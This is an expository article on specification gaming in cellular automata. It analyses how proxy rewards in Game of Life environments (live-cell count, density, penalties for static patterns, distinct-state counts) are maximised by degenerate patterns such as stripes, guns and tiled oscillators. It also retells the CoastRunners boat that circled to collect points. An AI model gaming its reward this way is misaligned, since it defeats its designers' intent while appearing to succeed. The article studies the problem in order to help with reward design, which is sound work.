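# Specification gaming in cellular-automaton environments: simple metrics and the degenerate patterns that maximise them

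## Cellular automata, proxy rewards and specification gaming

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, which all update at once by the same rule, based on the states of nearby cells. The mathematician John von Neumann began the subject in the mid-twentieth century to prove that a machine could build a copy of itself, and people have since used these grids to study how simple local rules produce complicated behaviour. Patterns in the grids are easy to measure, so the grids are also convenient for computer programs that search for the highest-scoring pattern, such as the one with the most live cells, or the densest, fastest or longest-lived.

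The top-scoring pattern is often disappointing. It may be a field of stripes, a device that grows forever by repeating one action, or something that scores well only because of a quirk in the measurement. Researchers in artificial intelligence call such a result specification gaming when it defeats the designer's intention. The documented cases in cellular automata are few and come mostly from small studies. Some of them involved no gaming, because the dull result was what the designer had asked for.

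### The Game of Life

The best-known cellular automaton is the Game of Life, or just Life, which the British mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It runs on a square grid, in principle infinite, where each cell is either live or dead. A cell's neighbours are the eight cells that touch it along an edge or at a corner. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives. Every other cell is dead at the next step, which players call a tick or a generation.

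A row of three live cells is enough to see the rules at work:

```
start         tick 1        tick 2
. . . . .     . . # . .     . . . . .
. # # # .     . . # . .     . # # # .
. . . . .     . . # . .     . . . . .
```

At the start, the middle cell has two live neighbours, so it survives. Each end cell has only one, the middle cell, so it dies. The empty cells directly above and below the middle each touch all three live cells, so they become live. Every other empty cell touches at most two live cells and stays empty. The three live cells now form a vertical row. On the second tick, the same counts apply, rotated ninety degrees, and the row becomes horizontal again.

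Births and deaths have to happen at the same time. Someone who removed the two dying cells before counting neighbours would find no births. *The Game of Life, Part I* (Gardner, 1970), the text of the magazine column that introduced Life to the public, gives Conway's method for avoiding this mistake on a checkerboard. The player puts a second black counter on every cell about to die and a white counter on every cell about to be filled, checks them all, and only then removes the dying cells.

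The three-cell row is a blinker, the simplest oscillator (a pattern that repeats in place). A still life is a pattern that never changes. The most common is the block, a two-by-two square. Each of its cells touches the other three and survives, and no empty cell nearby touches more than two live cells. A glider is a five-cell pattern that repeats while moving diagonally, one cell every four ticks.

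```
block      glider
# #        . # .
# #        . . #
           # # #
```

Conway called one cell per tick the speed of light because nothing on the board can move faster. The glider moves at a quarter of that speed. Life players call any pattern that travels across the board like the glider a spaceship.

Even these simple objects can make a score awkward to define. Gardner describes an oscillator, the pulsar, whose population cycles through 48, 56 and 72 live cells, so a score based on population depends on the tick chosen for the count.

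Growth is harder to get. Conway at first conjectured that no finite pattern could grow without limit and offered $50 for a proof or disproof. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Bill Gosper won the money that November with a gun, a pattern that stays in place and fires gliders. According to LifeWiki's *Conway's Game of Life*, the first glider appears on the 15th generation and another follows every 30 generations. Each glider adds five live cells, and on an infinite grid nothing removes them. On a computer with a fixed array, the edges of the grid help determine which pattern scores highest. Some programs treat everything beyond the edge as dead, while others join opposite edges, so that a glider leaving on the right comes back on the left. Either way, a grid of *N* cells has only 2^*N* possible states, so it must eventually repeat one if nobody interferes.

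*Growth and Decay in Life-Like Cellular Automata* (Eppstein, 2009) reports that the patterns seen to arise from random starts in Life are overwhelmingly small still lifes and oscillators of period two. In one set of experiments, the pulsar appeared about once in 20,000 distinct patterns, and an oscillator of period eight about once in 33 million. The patterns that enthusiasts admire most are engineered, such as a spaceship gun with more than 26,000 live cells. A search that starts from random patterns will find blocks and blinkers long before it finds any such engineered pattern.

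### Other rules

Life-like rules all use Life's square grid, two states and eight neighbours, and differ only in how many live neighbours a cell needs to be born or to survive. The usual notation lists those numbers after a B and an S, so Life is B3/S23. HighLife, B36/S23, also lets a dead cell with six live neighbours come to life. Each digit from 0 to 8 can be present or absent in either list, which gives 2^18, or 262,144, rules.

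The choice of rule can determine how hard a score is to earn. Suppose the task is to get a live cell outside any box drawn around the starting pattern, however large. Eppstein shows that under every rule with B1, a single live cell does this, spreading one cell further in all directions at each tick. In Life, a glider does it. Under a rule with no births on one, two or three neighbours, no pattern can do it (leaving aside B0, under which empty space fills up at once).

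A rule is additive if a cell's next state is the sum, modulo 2, of some cells in its neighbourhood, possibly inverted. A sum modulo 2 is 1 when an odd number of those cells are live and 0 when the number is even. The simplest examples run on a single row of cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* pictures one as a row of pupils, each of whom wears a hat to the next class if exactly one of the two pupils alongside is wearing one now. Writing *x*ᵢ(*t*) for the state of cell *i* at time *t*:

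*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *x*ᵢ₋₁(*t*) + *x*ᵢ₊₁(*t*)  (mod 2)

Starting from a single 1, Rule 90 produces 101, then 10001, then 1010101. A cell and its two immediate neighbours can be in eight combinations of states, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each. Those eight digits, read as a binary number, give the rule its name. For Rule 90 they are 01011010, which is 90 in binary. There are 256 such elementary rules.

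Authors differ over whether inverted sums count as additive. Wolfram, in *Additive [cellular automaton] rules*, excludes them and counts eight additive rules among the 256. *Simple Cellular Automata-Based Linear Models for the Shrinking Generator* (2010) includes them, which adds an inverted counterpart for each of Wolfram's eight and brings the total to sixteen.

### Where an optimiser comes in

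Life has no players, and its starting pattern determines everything that happens afterwards. An optimiser, meaning any procedure that tries options and moves towards those that score better, therefore needs something to vary. What it varies differs from case to case.

An optimiser may choose the starting pattern once and then leave the grid alone. *Conway's Gradient of Life* (2020) presents a board of 239 by 200 cells that shows no obvious image but turns, after one tick, into a recognisable portrait of Conway. Finding an exact predecessor would mean searching among 2^47,800 boards, so the method looks for an approximate one. The score of a pattern found this way depends entirely on how it evolves without further intervention.

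The agent may instead edit cells at every step. In CARLE, the simulator behind *Carle's Game* (2021), the agent observes the entire grid and picks cells to toggle before each update. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), the agent is an object on the board that moves among cells following Life's rules, and the cells next to it neither die nor come to life. *What would flourishing look like in Conway's Game of Life* proposes an environment in which the agent can change some cells at each step. Constant editing lets more things score well. A pattern that would otherwise collapse in a few steps can last as long as the agent keeps repairing it, and the highest score may come from a repeated behaviour of the agent rather than from an interesting pattern.

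A search can also be over the rules themselves. Conway did this by hand and, according to Gardner, experimented for a long time before settling on his rules. He wanted some patterns to apparently grow without limit, but with no simple proof that they did, and he wanted simple patterns to change for a good while before they died, became stable or began to repeat. Later researchers used genetic algorithms, which produce a population of candidate rules, keep the better ones and recombine them. The standard task, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to find a rule for a row of black and white cells that turns the whole row to whichever colour was in the majority at the start. Each candidate rule runs from many random starts, and its score is the fraction it gets right.

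### Rewards, fitness functions and proxies

In reinforcement learning an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more reward in total. SafeLife's is a typical construction. The designers assign a value *V* to each state *s* of the board and reward the agent at each step by the change:

*R*ₜ = *V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)

When the reward at each step is the change in the board's value, the rewards summed with equal weight over an episode equal the value of the final board minus that of the first. CARLE, by contrast, always returns a reward of zero, and users attach a "reward wrapper", code that computes a reward from the grid. The same environment can therefore be used with any number of objectives. Evolutionary search uses a fitness function to decide which candidates to keep. For specification gaming, it makes little difference whether a designer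 uses a reward or a fitness function.

It matters how closely the metric matches what the designer wants. People who experiment with cellular automata tend to want "interesting" or "lifelike" behaviour, and nobody has a formula for either. Eppstein complains that Wolfram's well-known classification of automata identifies interesting rules only by the absence of some known kind of boring behaviour, and that Life's own place in the scheme rests largely on convention. Without a formula, a designer scores a proxy, a quantity that is easy to compute and seems to go along with the real aim, such as population, density, speed, lifetime or entropy (roughly, how disordered the grid looks).

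### Specification gaming

Specification gaming is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). Many writers call it reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used that name for a clever, easy solution that formally maximises the objective but violates its spirit. One imagined example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and switches off its own vision. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives a mathematical definition, but the informal one is enough to classify the cellular-automaton cases.

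The stock example of specification gaming is an agent that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei trained on the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners and described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most players understand the aim as finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) uses the episode as a discussion exercise for students.

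In their retelling, Krakovna and colleagues call the points a shaping reward, an extra reward that a designer adds to guide an agent towards the real goal. According to OpenAI's own account, the designers used the game's existing score, without adding any rewards, and assumed that it would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

Four questions help explain specification gaming, in cellular automata as elsewhere: what the designer scored, what the designer wanted, what the optimiser found, and whether the designer regarded the result as a failure. In CoastRunners, the designer scored points for hitting targets but wanted the boat to finish the race. The optimiser found a way to score by driving the boat in circles, which the designer regarded as a failure. The circling boat is an example of a degenerate structure, a pattern or behaviour that scores highly but lacks what the score was meant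 to indicate. In cellular automata, the usual signs of degeneracy are repetition, endless growth, or dependence on some accident of the measurement.

The last of the four questions matters because the same behaviour can be a success or a failure depending on the designer's purpose. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the purpose is only to test whether a learning algorithm can maximise a given score, an agent that exploits a loophole has done well. Surprise is not a sign of gaming. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol astonished experts, and it was just what its designers had hoped for. Krakovna and colleagues place good and bad surprises on a single spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell them apart. The best evidence is then the designer's own account of the intention, which is weaker if the designer wrote it down only after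 seeing the result.

A dull optimum is therefore not gaming if the score was all that anyone wanted. If someone wants as many live cells as possible on a small board and uses population as the score, stripes are a good result. The same stripes would be degenerate for someone who counted live cells in the hope of finding something that looked alive.

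## Three simple rewards for the Game of Life and the patterns that would maximise them

In May 2020 sudhanshu_kasewa, an online forum user who wanted to design a reinforcement-learning environment, asked what reward to give an agent that could change some cells of a Life board at every step. The user considered three simple rewards and named a known pattern that the agent could use to game each one. If the reward were the total number of live cells, the agent could build a glider gun. If it were density, the agent could maintain the striped interior of a spacefiller, a pattern that grows outwards in all directions and leaves a regular texture behind. If the agent were penalised for life that stays still, it could build Karel's p177, an oscillator that repeats every 177 generations.

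Nobody trained an agent. The designer picked the patterns from those that Life enthusiasts had already built, and the replies are also arguments. The closest they come to an experiment is one commenter's remark that some friends had tried, inconclusively, to apply the game-playing program AlphaZero to a two-player version of Life. The case is therefore a thought experiment about what a very good optimiser would prefer, and it offers little evidence about what a real agent would learn. Its advantage over many reports of specification gaming is that the designer wrote down the complaint before any optimiser ran. The aim itself was loose. It was to work out what flourishing would look like if each cell stood for a small unit of sentience, such as a person, a family or a planet.

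### Total live cells

Gosper's gun consists of two "queen bee shuttles" and two blocks that stabilise them, according to LifeWiki's *Gosper glider gun*. A queen bee is a small pattern that reappears after 15 generations facing the other way, leaving behind a still life called a beehive, according to *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* (Brown, Karpovich and colleagues, 2023). After 15 more generations it returns to its starting position, where it would run into its own beehive. A block in the right place destroys the beehive and survives. In the gun, the two queen bees also meet every 30 generations, and each meeting releases a glider.

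The gun starts with 36 live cells, and each glider adds five. After *t* generations, where *t* is a multiple of 30, the population is

*P*(*t*) = 36 + 5(*t*/30) = 36 + *t*/6

A gun's population never stops growing, so it technically satisfies a request for as much life as possible. The designer, however, saw a line of isolated gliders crossing empty space.

It is also a poor answer by the reward's own standard, because a spacefiller grows much faster. Spacefillers can fill space to a density of one half, says LifeWiki, while their edges advance at half the speed of light in each of four directions. The filled region is roughly a diamond. After *t* generations its four tips are about *t*/2 cells from the centre, so its area is about *t*²/2, and half of those cells are live:

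*P*(*t*) ≈ *t*²/4

| Generation | Gosper's gun | Spacefiller (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 86 | 22,500 |
| 3,000 | 536 | 2,250,000 |
| 30,000 | 5,036 | 225,000,000 |

Under Life's rules alone, the population of a finite pattern can grow at most quadratically. A pattern that starts inside a square of side *L* can spread by at most one cell per tick in each direction, so after *t* ticks all its live cells lie inside a square of side *L* + 2*t*, which contains (*L* + 2*t*)² cells. The *Infinite growth* entry in the Life Lexicon, a glossary of Life terms, also gives quadratic growth as the fastest possible.

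It is slightly less certain that spacefillers are the best of the quadratic growers. LifeWiki treats this as proved, but the copy of the glossary that the Debian project distributes leaves room for an exception. The known density limit of one half applies to still lifes, so a repeating texture that oscillates might have a higher average density, and a spacefiller that spread such a texture at the same speed would outgrow the known ones.

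Suppose now that the agent's reward at each tick is the population, and that its score is the sum of these rewards over infinitely many ticks. The score is infinite for the gun, the spacefiller and even a single block, which has a population of 4 at every tick. An agent that compared only these totals would have no reason to prefer a spacefiller to a block.

There are several ways to resolve this, and they give different answers. One is to compare the running totals at some late time *T*. The gun's total is then about *T*²/12 and the spacefiller's is about *T*³/12, so the spacefiller is ahead by a factor of about *T*.

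Another is discounting, the usual device in reinforcement learning, which multiplies a reward *t* steps away by *γ*^*t* for some number *γ* between 0 and 1. Powers of *γ* shrink faster than *t*² grows, so every pattern's total is now finite. If the gun's body counts as a steady 36 cells, the totals are

- block: 4/(1 − *γ*)
- gun: 36/(1 − *γ*) + *γ*/(6(1 − *γ*)²)
- spacefiller: about *γ*(1 + *γ*)/(4(1 − *γ*)³), leaving out its starting cells

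With *γ* = 0.99 these come to 400, 5,250 and roughly half a million. Discounting restores the ranking, but the choice of *γ* matters. With *γ* = 0.9 the gun scores 375, and its gliders contribute only 15 of that. An agent that discounts this steeply gains almost nothing from growth and does best by crowding the board with live cells immediately.

Averaging the reward over time gives the block 4, while the two growing patterns, the gun and the spacefiller, tie at infinity. A designer could instead average the increase in population, much as SafeLife rewards changes in the value of its board. The gun then averages 1/6 per step, while the spacefiller's average still grows without limit.

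All of this assumes that the agent sets up a pattern and leaves it alone, but the proposed agent can keep intervening. An agent that can change three cells every tick does not need a gun. It can place three live cells in an L anywhere in empty space, and on the next tick the missing corner fills in to make a block. Repeating this every tick adds four permanent cells each time, 24 times the gun's rate. The result is a growing field of blocks, which is no more interesting than a stream of gliders.

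A learning agent would also be unlikely to stumble on a gun. According to LifeWiki, Gosper's gun first appeared semi-naturally in November 2022, from a symmetric random start, and even that was a variant made of four guns. Simpler patterns also grow for ever. The smallest have ten cells, and Nick Gotts and Paul Callahan showed in 1997 that no smaller pattern does so. One of the ten-cell patterns settles into a "switch engine" that travels across the board, leaving blocks behind it.

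A spacefiller is much harder to assemble. As of October 2024, the smallest known recipe for building one by colliding gliders used 897 gliders. However, enthusiasts have completed a "one-glider seed" for one variant, a stable arrangement that a single glider sets off. An agent could in principle build such a seed a little at a time and then fire one glider at it.

### Density

The designer wanted the environment to fit in finite memory, which removes the infinities and makes the first two rewards equivalent. On a board with a fixed number of cells *N*, density is population divided by *N*, so any pattern that maximises one also maximises the other.

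The gun is far from the best pattern on such a board. secretGeek, a programmer's wiki, demonstrates one on a board that wraps round at the edges, where it needs an eater, a small still life that absorbs gliders, because they would otherwise come round and wreck the gun. Gliders that leave every 30 generations travel seven and a half cells apart along the diagonal, so on a wrapping board of 100 by 100 cells, about 13 fit in the stream before it gets back to the gun. With the gun and the eater, that makes about 110 live cells, or 1 percent of the board.

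Stripes, in which rows are alternately all live and all dead, cover half the board. Each live cell has exactly two live neighbours, to its left and right, so it survives. Each dead cell has six, three above and three below, so nothing is born. On a wrapping board with an even number of rows, the pattern never changes, so the agent would not need to maintain the stripes, though the designer supposed it might find some way to do so. On an open board, the live cell at each end of a stripe has only one live neighbour and dies, so the stripes shrink from the ends unless something stabilises the edge.

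In a spacefiller, the advancing front does that job. The designer's illustration showed generation 50 of Max, a spacefiller Tim Coe found in October 1995. Max starts from 187 live cells in a 27-by-27 square and, according to LifeWiki's *Max*, fills the plane with zebra stripes. The designer called this outcome uninspiring and compared it to the people kept as batteries in *The Matrix*.

On an unbounded board, density depends on which area the live cells are divided by. If it is the smallest rectangle that contains the pattern, a single block scores the maximum of 1, since its four live cells fill a two-by-two square. A spacefiller scores about a quarter, because it grows as a half-full diamond that covers half of its bounding square. The agent's best policy would be to make one block and stop. The striped answer depends on a fixed window, which the post does not mention, though finite memory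 more or less imposes one.

### A penalty for static life

Stripes and blocks are both static, so the natural next step is to penalise static patterns. The post does not specify the exact function, and how it could be gamed depends on how the designer defines "static".

The simplest reading is a penalty for each cell that stays live throughout. LifeWiki calls these cells an oscillator's stator, and the cells that change its rotor. A blinker would incur a penalty for its middle cell. Karel's p177, which Karel Suhajda found in 2007, would incur none, because every cell that is ever live also dies at some point in the cycle. LifeWiki's *Karel's p177* therefore lists its volatility as 1.00. At its smallest, the pattern has 104 live cells, scattered around a square 62 cells wide.

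But on this reading the agent doesn't need such an elaborate pattern. Brown and colleagues name several smaller oscillators in which every cell changes, including the figure eight, with period 8, and the pentadecathlon, with period 15. These two have only 12 live cells each at their smallest. The pentadecathlon sometimes appears when random patterns settle, whereas Karel's p177 appears about once in 12.3 million starts of one highly symmetric type. An agent that learned anything under this penalty would probably learn to lay out pentadecathlons in rows.

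Suppose instead the scoring program stores the last *w* boards and penalises the agent whenever the current board matches one of them. Any oscillator with a period longer than *w* avoids this penalty, so Karel's p177 avoids it for *w* up to 176. The post also mentions an oscillator of period 312, which avoids it for *w* up to 311.

Each time the designer lengthened the memory, the agent could find an oscillator with a longer period. Brown and colleagues proved that Life is omniperiodic, meaning it has an oscillator of every period. In 2020, no oscillators of period 19, 34, 38 or 41 were known, and the last two, 19 and 41, were found in 2023. Long periods matter more to the designer, and oscillators with long periods had been known since the 1990s. The neatest construction uses the Snark, a stable pattern that turns a glider through 90 degrees, which Mike Playle discovered in 2013.

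Four Snarks at the corners of a tilted rectangle send a glider round and round. If the sides are *n* and *m* diagonal steps long, one lap covers 2*n* + 2*m* steps. A glider takes four generations per step, and each of the four Snarks delays it by two, so a lap takes

4(2*n* + 2*m*) + 8 = 8(*n* + *m* + 1) generations.

With eight evenly spaced gliders in the loop, the whole pattern repeats each time one glider reaches the position of the next, so the period is *n* + *m* + 1. The gliders must be at least 43 generations apart for the Snarks to recover, so this works for every period from 43 up. For a period of 177, both sides are 88 steps long. With a single glider, the period is the full lap, so sides totalling only 125 steps give a period of 1,008, which is longer than a memory of a thousand boards.

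### Counting distinct boards

Two commenters, Raemon and Dagon, proposed rewarding variety directly. Raemon would count the different states the board passes through before it starts to repeat. Dagon would count the different states of a finite board within a finite time. Raemon also wanted a finite board, so that a glider gun could not get an unlimited score from technically new positions. The designer liked the idea, partly because it takes little compute.

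If the agent sets up the board and leaves it alone, the number of distinct states equals the number of generations before the pattern enters its final cycle plus the length of that cycle. Raemon saw that the optimum might therefore be the longest possible loop. But a long loop need not contain much, as two examples that nobody raised in the exchange show with simple arithmetic.

The first is a lone glider. On a wrapping board of 100 by 100 cells, it returns to its starting position after 100 diagonal steps, or 400 generations. With one more column, it returns only when the number of steps is a multiple of both 100 and 101, which first happens after 10,100 steps, or 40,400 generations. The extra column therefore raises the glider's score from 400 different states to 40,400, all produced by five live cells. This fits Dagon's remark that the solutions could be very different for boards of different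 sizes and shapes.

The second example uses six oscillators, far enough apart that they never touch, with periods 3, 5, 7, 8, 11 and 13. The board as a whole repeats only when all six are back at their starting points together. No two of the periods share a factor, so that first happens after

3 × 5 × 7 × 8 × 11 × 13 = 120,120 generations.

According to LifeWiki's table, the smallest known oscillators of these periods have 12, 15, 28, 12, 33 and 34 live cells in their smallest phases, for a total of 134. They fit easily on a 100 by 100 board. Each oscillator completes its full cycle by the thirteenth generation, and the remaining 120,107 boards only combine the same phases in new ways. Adding a seventh oscillator, of period 17, takes another 36 cells and raises the number of distinct boards to 2,042,040.

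Life enthusiasts had met this problem when searching for new periods. Brown and colleagues call a combination of separate oscillators trivial because no single cell has the full period, and LifeWiki's table lists only oscillators in which at least one cell does. The first period-20 oscillator barely meets this condition. Brown and colleagues describe it as a period-4 oscillator that throws off sparks beside a period-5 oscillator. When a spark coincides with the edge of the period-5 oscillator, one extra cell between them comes on, and only that cell has period 20. People used to dismiss such patterns as "too boring to count" but later accepted them. Adding the condition to the reward would rule out the six separate oscillators but not the lone glider, because each cell on its board also takes 40,400 generations to repeat its on-off history.

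One commenter at first expected the count of distinct states to favour something boring and disorderly, but dropped that worry after playing with Life for a while. There is some reason to drop it if the agent only chooses the starting pattern, because random patterns usually settle down and then stop producing new boards. *The Maximal Lifespan of Patterns in Conway's Game of Life* studies how long random 20-by-20 patterns last when 37.5 percent of their cells begin live. In its author's earlier runs, such patterns had lived longest on average at that density.

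In the proposed environment, though, the agent edits the board at every step and can restart activity whenever the board settles. An agent can score at most *T* + 1 distinct boards in an episode of *T* steps, counting the first board. The six oscillators reach that maximum in an episode of a few thousand steps, and almost any run of random edits on a large board would too. The score does not distinguish these from a board that a person would find interesting.

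### A list of good structures

Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, suggested something he admitted was inelegant. The designer would write down at least ten kinds of structure that seem good, such as gliders, guns and other interesting shapes. The score would be a product over the list. If *n*ᵢ is the number of structures of type *i* and *d*ᵢ is how long they last, then for *k* types

*S* = (*n*₁*d*₁) × (*n*₂*d*₂) × … × (*n*ₖ*d*ₖ)

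on a large but finite grid, over a large but finite time. Because the terms multiply, a board that lacks any one type scores zero. That rules out stripes, and it rules out a board with nothing but guns.

This reward still allows tiling. Suppose that every structure can last for the whole episode, and that each copy of type *i* takes up *a*ᵢ cells, including the empty margin it needs. On a board of *A* cells, the agent must divide the space among the *k* types to maximise the product of the counts *n*ᵢ. Each *n*ᵢ is the space given to type *i* divided by the constant *a*ᵢ, so this is the same as maximising the product of the spaces. A product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so each type gets *A*/*k* cells, filled with copies packed as tightly as possible.

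If a board of 1,000 by 1,000 is divided equally among ten types of structure, each type gets 100,000 cells. If blocks are on the list, they can stand one empty cell apart, because every dead cell between them then has four live neighbours and stays dead. Each block with its margin takes up nine cells, so about 11,000 blocks would fit in their tenth of the board, and the other types would be packed into the other nine tenths in a similar way. Some structures produce others, as guns produce gliders, which makes the score harder to calculate, but it still rises with every extra copy that fits.

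Kokotajlo foresaw the densely packed grid but did not expect it to be a problem, because he doubted that anyone could construct one. That doubt looks mistaken for still lifes and for oscillators that do not disturb their neighbours. It is more reasonable for guns, whose gliders would hit their neighbours, although an eater in front of each gun turns it into a closed unit that the agent could also repeat. It is unclear whether an agent could learn to build ten such grids, and Kokotajlo thought that stopping the shapes from colliding might itself require some organisation.

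Other replies tried to discourage repetition. One suggested credit equal to the logarithm of the number of copies, so that the hundredth glider would add less than the second. This changes less than it seems to, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(*n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *n*ₖ) = log *n*₁ + log *n*₂ + … + log *n*ₖ

If every type is present and lasts equally long, the two scores rank all boards in the same order, so the same ten plantations score highest. The logarithm would change the agent's incentive to add each further copy, which could affect training.

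Adding one point for each good type present and subtracting one for each bad type removes the incentive to tile. A board gets the maximum score if it holds one specimen of every good type and none of the bad types. With ten good types, an agent could place one specimen of each in a corner and score the maximum of 10. Filling the rest of the board with stripes would not lower the score unless stripes were on the bad list.

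The designer had two objections to lists of any kind. One was the amount of computation needed, since the program would have to search the board for every listed pattern at every step, and interesting structures in Life can be enormous. The designer gave the example of a processor that plays Tetris and occupies 2,940,928 by 10,295,296 cells, about 30 trillion in total. Kokotajlo answered that the program could check a random sample of regions at random times and create much the same incentive. For small patterns, even a full search is manageable. A glider has four phases in each of four directions, or 16 forms, so looking for gliders everywhere on a million-cell board takes 16 million comparisons per step.

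The other objection is harder to meet: a list restricts the agent to shapes the designer already finds interesting, when the designer hoped it would discover new ways of achieving whatever was valuable. Kokotajlo replied that an agent would find new ways to achieve almost any goal, including this one. That is probably true of its methods, since nobody had told the agent how to build ten kinds of structure side by side, but it would still earn nothing for a new kind of structure.

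Kokotajlo defended the list on the grounds that value is complex. If nobody can specify flourishing simply in the real world, he argued, there is no reason to expect a simple formula for it in Life. Real flourishing combines the order of people and societies with disorder, since these differ from one another and keep recombining. This is a good reason to distrust a one-line reward, but it gives little support to a list of ten shapes, which is also a fairly simple specification and is maximised by a pattern that is entirely ordered.

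Whether a score is a plausible proxy for value also depends on what a cell stands for. Another commenter thought that a cell was closer to an atom than to a person, and nobody values the number of atoms in motion. If that is right, no score that counts cells is a plausible proxy, and value in Life would have to lie in larger patterns that are common without being too repetitive. The designer agreed with much of this but still needed something that a computer could evaluate at every step. The designer provisionally planned to release a first version that rewarded new board states and then decide whether to build on it.

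## Agents rewarded for population in the Game of Life and SimCity

The simplest reward considered for that imagined environment, the number of live cells, has also been tried on real agents. Earle (2019), in *Using Fractal Neural Networks to Play SimCity 1*, trained neural networks to raise the population of a Life board and, separately, the population of a simulated city. Earle mainly wanted to know whether an agent that had learned on a small board could manage a larger one. He added Life because the city simulator itself relies heavily on cellular automata.

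### One live cell per tick

Each episode begins with a random board where each cell has a 20 percent chance of being alive. The agent sees the whole board and chooses one cell to bring to life, the automaton runs for one tick, and the agent chooses again. The reward at each step is the number of live cells. A cell that survives to the end of the episode therefore adds one point at every remaining tick, so early, permanent additions add the most reward.

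The trained agents made this kind of addition. They branched out from cells that were already alive, laid paths across the board in a few broad strokes, and then filled in the detail. The finished structures caused no births or deaths. Where part of the board was still changing, the agents worked around it.

The rules of the environment explain a good deal of this behaviour. A cell placed in the middle of empty space has no live neighbours, so it dies on the next tick and leaves nothing behind. A new cell lasts only if it touches two or three live ones, which forces the agent to build outwards from whatever is already there. Three small still lifes show how a structure can grow one cell at a time:

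```
tub        boat       ship
. # .      # # .      # # .
# . #      # . #      # . #
. # .      . # .      . # #
```

A boat is a tub with one corner filled in, and a ship is a boat with the opposite corner filled in. Each new corner has two live neighbours and survives, and no dead cell ends up with exactly three, so nothing else changes. An agent could go from tub to ship in two ticks and gain two permanent cells. *Maximum population of an n X n stable pattern*, an entry in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists six as the most live cells a stable three-by-three pattern can hold, so the agent would then have to build outside that square to gain more.

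The network that did best on Life uses the 7-by-7 square around a cell to decide whether to build there. Effects in Life spread by at most one cell per tick, so that square is enough to predict the middle cell for three ticks. This is plenty for adding a stable cell, but very little for planning anything that takes dozens of ticks. A "fractal" network, named for the self-similar way its layers connect, could take in 33 by 33 cells but scored lower. Earle concluded that local strategies matter most in this task. He also points out that future reward is easy for the network to predict, since setting all the weights to 1 in the part that predicts it makes that part count the live cells, which is exactly the reward.

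The agents coped with larger boards only when fewer cells were alive at the start, because otherwise there was too much activity to build around. When a person placed a live cell next to one of the agent's structures, the agent often started a new branch there at once.

Earle was not sure that the agents had found the best strategy. He wondered whether an agent could instead build something that set off "a calculated bursting-forth of life" and filled the board faster than the agent could by itself. On a large board, a spacefiller would be faster because its population grows with the square of the time, whereas an agent adding one lasting cell per tick would need about 2,000 ticks to fill half of a 64-by-64 board, or 2,048 cells. But an agent in this environment could hardly assemble a growing pattern, because most of them need many live cells in exact places at once. It could not build even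 a five-cell glider in empty space, since the first cell would die before the second arrived.

Earle suggested two changes that would ease this problem without altering the reward. Letting the agent build less often during an episode would make it more worthwhile to build something that grows. Alternating several builds with several ticks would let the agent finish a moving or growing structure before the automaton acted on it.

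Earle's doubt is a good reason not to call the result specification gaming. He rewarded the agents for live cells and they produced them, but he wondered whether they could have done so sooner. If a burst of growth would score higher, then the agents failed to maximise the reward, and a better optimiser would fix the problem. The boat in CoastRunners, by contrast, outscored human players by going in circles, and a better optimiser would have circled more efficiently.

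### The limit of one half

An agent that builds only stable structures will eventually run out of room. The stripes in the thought experiment, alternating rows of live and dead cells, never change, and half of their cells are live. Elkies (1997) proved in *The still-Life density problem and its generalizations* that no still life on the infinite plane is denser.

The proof needs only one of Life's rules. In a still life no live cell has more than three live neighbours, since it would otherwise die, and this condition alone is enough to give the limit. A simple count gets most of the way there. Let *d* be the fraction of cells that are live, and count the contacts between live and dead cells. Each live cell has at most three live neighbours and therefore touches at least five dead ones, which gives at least 5*d* contacts per cell of the board. Each dead cell touches at most six live ones,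 because if seven or eight of the surrounding cells were live, one of them would have four live neighbours. That gives at most 6(1 − *d*) contacts, so

5*d* ≤ 6(1 − *d*), and hence *d* ≤ 6/11, or about 0.545.

If live cells could have no more than two live neighbours, the 5 would become a 6 and the limit would be exactly one half. Elkies closes the remaining gap by dividing the plane into regions, each made up of the points closest to one live cell under a suitable measure of distance, and showing that the regions have an average area of at least two cells. He calls it surprising that allowing a third live neighbour permits many more patterns with density one half but none with a higher density.

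Chu, Stuckey and Garcia de la Banda, in *Using relaxations in Maximum Density Still Life*, give a simpler proof that also works for finite boards. They assign every cell an area of 2. A live cell keeps its own area. They cut a dead cell's area into two pieces of 1 and give these to live cells that share an edge with it:

- If one or two live cells share an edge with the dead cell, each gets a piece.
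- If three do, the two that face each other get one each.
- If four do, none of them gets anything.

They check every possible neighbourhood and show that each live cell ends up with an area of at least 4. (One arrangement falls short by 1, but it always occurs beside another that has 1 to spare.) The number of live cells is therefore at most a quarter of the total area, so at most half of the cells can be live. Any area above 4 per live cell counts as waste. Stripes have no waste, because each live cell gets one piece from the dead cell above it and one from the dead cell below.

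On a finite board surrounded by dead cells, live cells along the edge can also use some area from outside. An *n*-by-*n* board has 4*n* cells just beyond its edges, and each contributes an area of 1. The total is then 2*n*² + 4*n*, and if *W* is the amount wasted,

live cells = *n*²/2 + *n* − *W*/4.

The extra *n* is what allows a finite board to be more than half full. The densest still life on an 8-by-8 board consists of nine blocks:

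```
# # . # # . # #
# # . # # . # #
. . . . . . . .
# # . # # . # #
# # . # # . # #
. . . . . . . .
# # . # # . # #
# # . # # . # #
```

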